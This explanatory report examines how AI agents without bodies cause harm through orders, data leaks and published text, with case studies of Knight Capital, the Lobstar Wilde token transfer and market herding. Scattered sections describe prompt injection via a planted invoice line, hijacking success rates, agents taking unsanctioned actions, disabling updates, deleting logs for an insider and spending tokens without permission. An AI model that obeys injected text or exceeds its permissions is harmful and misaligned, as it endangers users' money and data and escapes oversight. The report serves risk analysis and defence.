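# How AI agents cause harm without a physical body: market movement, data leakage and misinformation

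## How software with no body can cause harm

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction at each step. Some agents control physical equipment, such as motors, valves or robot arms, but many do not. Agents without such equipment can still place orders on an exchange, send files and publish text. People and other programs act on those outputs, so the agent can lose money, expose private data or spread misinformation (false or misleading statements, whether or not anyone meant to deceive).

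Researchers disagree about where ordinary software ends and agents begin. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the time of GPT-4, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree. They call a system more "agentic" the harder its goals, the more varied its environment and the less supervision it needs. They distinguish this from having a body, and note that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead set out five levels according to who controls the program. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to run, when and how. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code of its own, but the harms described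 below require only the fourth level.

### One agent at work

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model and the "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. A tool is a function that lets an agent take an action, such as sending an email, placing an order or posting to a website. The model itself only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the scaffolding runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

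Suppose a small firm asks an agent to pay this month's suppliers. The agent uses an email tool to retrieve three invoices and a second tool to confirm that the amounts match the purchase orders. It then sends a sum and an account number to a payment tool, and the bank's system returns a confirmation. The agent pays the other invoices in the same way and reports that the work is finished. *AgentDoG* (2026), a safety-monitoring framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, represents such a run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of an action and the observation that follows it. The framework examines the whole sequence because the final report can look harmless even when an earlier payment was harmful.

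How much damage the agent can do depends heavily on its permissions, meaning what its accounts and credentials technically allow it to read or do, whether or not anyone intended it. The firm meant the agent to pay known suppliers, but if the bank credential works for any account, the agent has permission to pay anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a hypothetical example of the same gap. A company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider had no authority to order the deletion.

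### Three routes from output to injury

Software with no body can cause harm in three ways. It can place an order or make a payment that changes prices or ownership, as when the trading agent Lobstar Wilde made a costly error. It can send a message that moves data to someone who should not have it, as could have happened with EchoLeak, a hidden instruction aimed at an AI assistant. It can also publish a statement that changes what people or programs believe. For example, one agent published an attack on a software maintainer.

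In all of these cases, the agent's act is small, and somebody or something else completes the harm. For example, an exchange matches the order, or a bank moves the money. The chain is often longer with leaked data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that whoever receives confidential information can use it to damage the victim's reputation or finances, and to identify more people to attack. A published falsehood causes harm only when a reader, or a program that scans the text, acts on it. The intermediary can also be another agent. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company's other agents come to rely on its procurement agent and trust whatever it sends them, so one compromise spreads through decisions that nobody reviews again.

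AI agents could also cause bodily injury, since a person can carry out the physical act. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent that cannot take a forbidden action itself might send a permitted email persuading a human to take it. An agent with a telephone tool could also tie up an emergency line. These scenarios are hypothetical and should carry less weight than the recorded financial and privacy losses.

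### Orders, liquidity and price impact

The market route needs a little more explanation, because an order can harm people who had no part in the trade. An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the prices at which traders are waiting to buy and sell and how many shares they want to trade at each. A market order trades immediately with the best offers in the book. Liquidity is the amount of buying and selling interest available close to the current price. Here is the buying side of a small, invented order book:

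| Price a buyer will pay | Shares wanted at that price |
|---|---|
| $9.99 | 200 |
| $9.95 | 300 |
| $9.80 | 500 |
| $9.50 | 1,000 |

An agent that sells 100 shares gets $9.99 for each, and the best price on offer does not change. If it sells 1,000 at once, it uses up the first three rows, receiving $1,998, $2,985 and $4,900, a total of $9,883, or about $9.88 a share. The best remaining buyer offers only $9.50, so the price available to the next seller has dropped by almost 5%. The change in a price caused by an order is called price impact, and it is larger when the order is large relative to the buying and selling interest available. If buyers had wanted 5,000 shares at $9.99, the same sale would have left the best price unchanged.

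The agent's owner would have received $107 more if all 1,000 shares had sold at $9.99. Other investors may lose more. Suppose one has left a standing instruction to sell 1,000 shares if the price falls below $9.85. The agent's last trade, at $9.80, triggers that instruction, and the shares sell for $9.50. New buyers may restore the price a minute later, but this investor has already sold.

### Four causes

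A payment to the wrong account can look the same in the bank's records whatever caused it. The cause matters because a safeguard against one cause may not work against another.

The simplest way an AI agent can cause harm is by making a mistake, such as misreading a document or entering the wrong amount. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites agents in everyday commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

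Hijacking requires an attacker, who places text in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page. The agent wrongly treats that text as an instruction. This technique is called prompt injection. In the supplier example, an attacker might add a line to one of the invoices instructing the agent to send all payments to a new account. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from CAISI, a centre within NIST, traces the weakness to agents receiving the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data together, without a clear separation between them.

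CAISI's staff tested an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office work. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one the testers devised for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Across five malicious tasks, repeating the attack raised the average success rate from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The model is long out of date, and the rates are little guide to current agents. Still, given the gap between 11% and 81%, a developer who tests only against known attacks may badly overestimate an agent's resistance.

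Misuse by the operator is different because the agent does what the person running it wants. Someone might direct an agent to steal files or publish false reports, and a more reliable agent would do this better.

Finally, an agent may pursue its goal by means nobody authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that must keep a system running as much as possible, and switches off security updates because they require restarts. There are also real cases. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at a cyber security test, with no known harm.

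Other classifications use different categories. Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, vulnerabilities and abuses, which puts error and unauthorised means together under failure. NIST also has a category for uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat, and another for models with a deliberately planted backdoor. Error and unauthorised means are worth separating because greater competence may not fix both. It should help an agent that errs, since that agent has usually missed its goal. But an agent that switches off updates to avoid restarts has met its target, and greater competence might only give it more ways to do so.

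### Five properties for comparing cases

An agent's speed matters relative to how fast people can monitor it. Somebody has time to notice the problem if an agent sends one mistaken payment a day, but not if it sends a thousand in a minute. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' activity can outpace human monitoring. Scale is the amount of money, data or audience that an action reaches. It need not depend on speed, since a single email can carry an entire customer database.

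Some of these harms are easier to reverse than others. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, while a cryptocurrency transfer may be final. A recipient can delete a leaked file but cannot be made to forget its contents, and a correction may never reach everyone who read the original claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions. The company used its Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement that a person approve an action before it takes effect, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

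Those figures are reassuring about typical calls but much less so about rare ones. The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in the sample. Because the sample counts individual calls, long coding sessions with many repeated file edits make up a large part of it. Anthropic also examined each call in isolation, so it could not see whether a series of harmless-looking steps added up to something worse.

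Detectability is how easily someone can discover the harm and trace it to the agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through it. Because the logs attribute every action to a trusted agent, they appear legitimate and delay discovery. Even a model's developer may have little information about what an agent did. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated.

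Correlated agents tend to act alike at the same time. Stein observes that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one faulty update could cause failures in many places at once. In the order book above, ten small orders to sell 100 shares, each from a different agent, would push the price down as far as one order to sell 1,000, provided they all arrive before new buyers do. Stein also raises the prospect of "agent bank runs", in which financial agents all withdraw money at once, but describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical and not yet realised.

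### How many agents have tools that act

How much this matters in practice depends on what agents can do. In the largest study of that question, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers package MCP tools in small programs called servers. Stein found 73,338 possible servers on two public platforms, the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and narrowed these to 19,388 after checks.

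The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web, and reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

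| Kind of tool | Share of tools published | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

A little over a third of published tools can act, but developers download them far more than the rest. The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives 24% as the starting figure.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control physical devices, such as robotic arms, are only one class of action tool. Others run code, operate a computer or use particular applications.

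Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Their share of all downloads rose from 41% to 50%. This makes the three routes harder to police one at a time, because an agent with a browser could make a payment, send a message or publish a post without a dedicated tool. Dedicated payment tools also multiplied, with the number of servers that could execute payments rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

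Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and those records show that someone installed a server, but not that an agent ever called its tools. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Software development and other IT work account for 90% of server downloads, so many of the "actions" are probably edits to code. However, the study omits companies' private tools, which may include some of the more consequential ones. The shift towards action seems well supported, but the share of agents that regularly move money or publish text remains unknown.

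### Where two taxonomies put these harms

Published taxonomies of AI risk differ over whether to sort cases by cause or by effect. *AgentDoG* separates the two by labelling each case for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed, and the real-world harm, of which it lists ten types. It criticises flat lists that put prompt injection next to unauthorised access, because prompt injection is a source of risk, while unauthorised access is how a risk shows itself.

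*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a much broader collection of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. One of its two classifications covers causes, recording whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven domains. Neither was built around the three routes, so the placements below involve some judgement.

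| Route | Type of harm in *AgentDoG* | Domain in Slattery |
|---|---|---|
| Order or payment | Financial and economic | No single match; socioeconomic, misuse, or system failure |
| Message | Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy and security |
| Published statement | Information ecosystem and societal, or reputational and interpersonal | Misinformation, or misuse if deliberate |

Leaked data fits easily into both the repository and *AgentDoG*. Financial loss has no obvious place in the repository, because some of its domains describe effects while "malicious actors and misuse" describes a cause. A trading loss could therefore fall under different domains depending on who was to blame. The repository's causal labels also fit hijacking poorly, because a human intends the harm but an AI carries it out. *AgentDoG* handles that case better, with indirect prompt injection as the source, unauthorised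 disclosure as the failure and loss of privacy as the harm. However, it handles correlated agents poorly because it assesses one agent's run at a time. If ten agents each sold 100 shares, each run would look unremarkable, and none of the labels would record the fall in price.

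## Two costly errors by trading software: Knight Capital and Lobstar Wilde

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. This is the best documented trading loss by a runaway program. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI, so the case does not show how often AI models make mistakes. It is a useful precedent because an order affects prices in the same way whatever kind of program sent it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, also worked out in detail what went wrong.

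### The failure of 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If the old code ran again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent was complete.

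In July 2012 Knight prepared for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 parent orders, the router generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight accidentally bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. During the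 crisis, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million (Popper, 2012), and the SEC later put it at over $460 million. Within days the company raised $400 million from investors, and it acknowledged that the crisis would otherwise have threatened its ability to keep operating (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The orders also had a large effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Other people trading those stocks got better or worse prices as a result, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

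### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

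The rule therefore requires checks before an order leaves the firm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that appear erroneous because they duplicate others or fall outside set price or size limits. The broker must apply those price and size limits to single orders or to the total over a short period.

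The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It cannot rely on a customer's promise to run its own checks, although it may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Most of Knight's order checks came before the router, so they covered the 212 legitimate orders going in but not the millions coming out. One check capped the price of child orders, but it did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the market opened, which included all 212. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped much either, because the average trade was only about 100 shares and the error was visible only in the total.

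### Which check would have stopped Knight, and when

| Check | When it could have worked | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving its counter | 2005 | Knight did not retest it |
| Have a second technician inspect the servers | 27 July to 1 August 2012 | Nobody inspected them |
| Act on automated error emails | From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August | Staff did not act on 97 emails |
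| Compare the router's output with the orders it received | Moments after 9:30 a.m. | Knight had no such check |
| Block orders once a position limit is reached | About a second after the errors began | The limit blocked nothing |

The last row refers to an account in which Knight's systems placed trades they could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a working limit would have blocked further orders within a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which would be $140,000 on a $2 million position.

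This is a rough estimate, since the trades did not arrive at a steady pace and some orders would already have been on their way. The rule required a capital limit for the whole firm, which Knight had not linked to order entry. Even a much looser limit of $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

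Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty over the August failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that still set unreasonable limits, exclude some kinds of order from their checks, or rely on outside vendors' tools without understanding them. It recommends "hard" blocks that stop bond orders outright, and volume limits suited to thinly traded securities. It also warns that AI agents may act beyond the authority their users intended.

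Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced trading agents for retail customers in 2026, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) found that every platform's terms put the risk of bad investment decisions on the customer. If an agent trades shares through a US broker, the Market Access Rule should cover its orders too. But the rule is mainly meant to limit danger to the broker and the market, so an agent that spends a customer's last $5,000 on the wrong share could pass every check.

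### Lobstar Wilde's $320 gift

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it with OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents, and gave it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token whose value comes mostly from its popularity), and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

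On 22 February 2026 an X user called "treasure David" asked the agent for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent decided to give him LOBSTAR tokens instead and sent about 52.4 million of them, its entire holding. The tokens were worth between 800 and 1,400 times what he had asked for, depending on the valuation.

ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, relays one of the two main explanations, an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number from another program and sent 52.439 million. The arithmetic is plausible, since 52,439 tokens would have been worth roughly $250 to $440 at the reported valuations. However, the theory does not explain why exactly a thousand times the intended amount happened to equal the agent's whole balance.

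Pash gives a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. Earlier that day, the agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name was longer than 200 characters. The software could not reload the conversation, so Pash started a new session. The agent's saved files survived, but none of them recorded the gift of tokens. The agent read its old messages and resumed its habit of giving tokens to people who begged for money. It bought about $300 worth for treasure David, checked its balance only after the purchase, and mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought.

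Pash's account is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent everything and he could examine the agent's records. Both explanations could be true. The missing record would explain why the agent did not expect a large balance, and a decimal error could explain why 52 million tokens looked like $300 worth. However, Pash does not mention a decimal error, and he writes that the agent saw the number 52 million. He also rules out prompt injection. Either way, the transfer was an error, since treasure David had asked for only 4 SOL.

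### How much the tokens were worth

The agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars in a post on X. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, gives $441,000, and Pash gives $450,000. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 when ForkLog published its article.

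The recipient sold tokens for only about $40,000, which is 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher one. The valuations multiply the number of tokens by a recent price, but liquidity was low and his sale pushed that price down. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that he sold only part of the holding, in which case he may have made more later.

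LOBSTAR's price then recovered as the story spread. Whale Alert reports a rise of about 32%, which does not fully explain the difference between $250,000 and $441,000, so the figures may cover different periods. The agent also received fees whenever people traded the token. By the end of the day, according to Pash, its wallet held more than $300,000, six times what he had put in. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents cause serious financial damage, but it shows how an agent can give away everything it controls in one step.

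### Limiting the loss

Two simple checks in the wallet software would have limited this error. One could refuse any transfer worth more than $500, and the other any gift more than 10% above the amount requested. The table shows the most the agent could send in one transfer for the real request and for a larger, invented one, with the agent's tokens valued at $441,000.

| Safeguard | Request for 4 SOL ($320) | Request for $100,000 |
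|---|---|---|
| None | $441,000 | $441,000 |
| Comparison with the request | $352 | $110,000 |
| $500 cap | $500 | $500 |
| Both | $352 | $500 |

With both checks, the largest possible transfer to treasure David would have been $352, or about 42,000 tokens. Since the agent meant to give away $320, the error could have cost at most $32. Comparing the transfer with the request catches an agent's slip but does not protect against a stranger who asks for too much, so the cap is also needed.

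The checks would work only if the wallet software looked up the token's price itself. If it relied on the agent's estimate, 52 million tokens would have been approved as a $300 gift. The Market Access Rule avoids a similar problem by putting the checks under the broker's control, and a cap on an agent should likewise be set where the agent cannot change it.

A cap on each transfer also doesn't prevent repeated transfers. The agent could still have given away its whole holding in 882 payments of $500, which a fast program might do in minutes. A daily limit of $2,000 would prevent this. Knight's losses came entirely from millions of small trades, so a limit on the total matters more than a limit on each order.

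An owner can also give the agent a separate account with only as much money as the owner can afford to lose. Finder lists this among Robinhood's safeguards. Pash had similarly given his agent a wallet with $50,000. But anyone can send tokens to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the strangers' gift raised the possible loss far above the amount he had chosen.

### Cancelled trades and final transfers

An exchange can cancel some trades made in error, but Knight had to honour most of its erroneous trades. According to NPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012), the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the day's opening price.

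The rules on cancelling trades are strict for a good reason. The people who traded with Knight had done nothing wrong and may already have made other trades based on those prices. In a statement summarised by the law firm CMS (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, argued that clear cancellation rules had given the market certainty. She also credited circuit breakers, which paused trading in some of the affected stocks.

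Cryptocurrency has no equivalent of the exchange's decision. A blockchain is a record of transactions, with copies held by many independent computers. Once they have accepted a transfer, no bank or exchange can undo it, and the sender can only ask for the money back. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* found no indication that anyone reversed Lobstar Wilde's transfer. Checks before a transfer are therefore even more important than they are on a stock exchange.

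### Do agents with cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that the combination is dangerous in ways that ordinary money is not. They give three reasons:

- Nobody can easily freeze an agent's funds or reverse its payments, whether the cause is error, misuse or a badly chosen goal.
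- Blockchain addresses do not carry real names, so it may be hard to tell which agent, or whose, is responsible.
- An agent can use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money automatically when some condition is met. Criminals who would not trust an agent to pay them might trust the contract.

Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking victims' money even if someone shut the agent down. They also cite real incidents, including an attack that made an agent called AIxbt send $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency to the attacker. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an internal OpenAI model spent test tokens without permission, although the tokens had little real value.

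The best reply, which Marino and Juels consider themselves, is that these are old blockchain harms carried out by a new kind of user. People have long sent cryptocurrency to the wrong address and used it to run pyramid schemes. Blockchains are also less lawless than the argument implies. The exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify customers, and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze funds. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once.

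Marino and Juels answer that agents bring their own problems, because they can operate at great scale, make unusual errors and pursue goals their owners did not intend. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but they do not show that the harm is of a new kind. The Lobstar Wilde case mostly supports the critics. The agent lost track of its holdings in a crash, which was a failure peculiar to AI agents, but a careless person could have made the same transfer, and a spending cap would have stopped either of them. There is a stronger case that the harm is new when an agent runs on computers no single person controls and pays its own costs, since its owner might be unable to switch it off. Marino and Juels describe tools for building such agents, but the pyramid scheme remains hypothetical.

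## Many trading agents selling at the same time

Knight Capital's losses came from one faulty router. Prices can collapse even when every program works as intended, if many of them sell at once. This is a form of herding, in which many traders or agents make the same trade at about the same time. The checks that Knight lacked would not prevent such a collapse, because each firm can stay within its own limits while the combined selling overwhelms the available buyers.

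### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. The programs involved followed fixed rules, as Knight's did.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September. The indices were already down about 4% for the day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program set the pace of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

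High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose without many new buyers, and the fund's program sold faster because its pace depended on volume. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size earlier in the year had taken more than five hours.

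At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover. Meanwhile many firms had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving abnormally, and some sell orders found almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3 p.m. most prices were close to their earlier levels. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell as much as about 9% below the previous day's close and ended the day down 3.2%.

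Ross and colleagues treat the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting at the same time. That description fits the high-frequency traders and the firms that withdrew, but a single very large order came first. The crash is therefore better evidence that automated traders can make a fall in prices worse than that similar programs can start one on their own.

### The circuit breakers that followed

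A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. The United States had a market-wide breaker in 2010, but it only paused trading after the Dow fell at least 10%, so it did not stop the Flash Crash. Exchanges added pauses for individual shares that June. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement for those pauses and lower market-wide thresholds, and both took effect in 2013.

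| What the rule covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger companies' shares, above $3 | 5% from the average price of the last five minutes | No trades beyond that price; a five-minute pause if the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Most other listed shares above $3 | 10% from the same average | The same |
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt |
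| Whole market, level 2 | 13% fall | 15-minute halt |
| Whole market, level 3 | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |

The limits for individual shares are wider near the end of the day, and the first two market-wide levels do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The new 7% threshold would have halted trading on 6 May 2010, when the S&P 500 fell to more than 8% below its previous close.

### How Kohli's simulated agents trade

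AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings could produce a slower version of the same feedback. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates thousands of clients whose agents invest in cash and 20 large US shares. The shares' underlying returns come from real records for 1990 to 2022, drawn in random blocks. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market's value. Each simulated day runs as follows:

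1. **Forming a view.** Each agent estimates the shares' future returns. Its estimate combines an opinion common to all AI models, one specific to the company that provides its model, and one specific to the client. It also assumes that recent price trends will partly continue.
2. **Allocating.** Each client has a long-term plan with between 30% and 90% of the money in shares. The agent adjusts this towards the shares it prefers, but only when the client starts a conversation. The chance of that is 10% on a day after no market movement, and 40% after a day when the market moves by twice its usual amount.
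3. **Checking the risk.** This happens every day, whether or not the client is in touch. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility (the typical size of price movements) goes above a target. Three in ten halve the client's exposure to shares if the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.
4. **Trading.** The agent carries out all the resulting trades the same day.

The simulation then adds up the orders and moves prices. Price impact grows with the square root of the imbalance that the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling moves prices twice as much.

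Suppose a client holds $60,000 in shares and has a volatility target of 12% a year under Kohli's rule. If a bad week raises the volatility estimate to 16%, the agent multiplies the holding by 12/16 and sells $15,000 of shares. One such sale barely affects prices, but many agents estimate volatility the same way and sell on the same day. Their orders push prices down, which raises the estimate again, so the agents may sell more after the next day's risk check.

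### How many independent opinions there are

Kohli also calculates how many independent decision-makers would produce as much variety of opinion as all of these clients together. For a very large number of clients, the formula is:

Effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)C], where C = p + (1 − p)H

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client. The rest comes from the AI models, and p is the share of the rest that is common to all providers' models. H measures how concentrated the providers are. It is the sum of the squares of their market shares, so it equals 1 if one provider serves everyone and 0.1 if ten providers serve equal numbers.

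The formula follows from comparing two clients picked at random. H is also the chance that they have the same provider. If they do, the model-driven parts of their views are identical; otherwise, those parts have a correlation of p. The average correlation between those parts is therefore H + (1 − H)p, which equals C. Multiplying C by 1 − h accounts for the personal part of each view and gives the average correlation between two clients' views. The effective number is 1 divided by that correlation.

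With h = 0.4, p = 0.48 and H = 0.66, C is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or about 0.82. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.49, and 1 divided by 0.49 is about 2.0. So the clients' average view varies as much as the average of two independent investors' views, however many clients there are. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs. The first three results are Kohli's, and the last applies the same formula.

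| Assumption | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' shares of chatbot use (H = 0.66) | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| Providers' shares of business spending (H = 0.28) | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited number of equal providers (H near 0) | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| Chatbot shares, but more personal advice (h = 0.8) | 0.82 | 6.1 |

None of these inputs measures how people's agents invest. The figure for H comes from general chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. Kohli assumed a value for h and based p on experiments by Ross and colleagues.

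### Faster trading, larger losses

The effective number was a poor guide to market-wide falls. Kohli measures these falls by "tail loss", the five-day fall caused by agents' own trading that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. The tail loss was 0.62% of the index when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. Across the simulations, a 1% increase in the agents' share went with a 0.47% increase in the tail loss (an elasticity of 0.47), so doubling their share would raise the loss by about 39%. The square-root rule for price impact implies an elasticity of about 0.5, so this result largely reflects Kohli's assumption about how prices respond to orders.

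A second comparison isolates the effect of constant monitoring and immediate trading. Kohli gave the same views to a conventional robo-adviser, an automated service that reviewed each client every 21 trading days. It reviewed different clients on different days. Tail losses under the AI agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as under the robo-adviser. When agents managed 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of 0.79 either way, a range from almost no difference to more than double. Constant monitoring probably makes losses worse in this model, but by an uncertain amount.

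Everyday volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A regulator who watched only that figure could miss the danger, which appeared mostly in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the 39.7% fall became 8.58 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, the fall became 1.48 points shallower because agents sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

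### What reduced the losses

Kohli tested several safeguards on identical simulated markets with agents managing 5% of the total.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Vary the risk rules between clients | −52% |
| Spread trades over five days | −24% |
| Limit agents' share of trading | −35% |
| All three together | −63% |
| Ten equal providers | No clear effect |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% |
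| Large random changes to agents' views | +12% |

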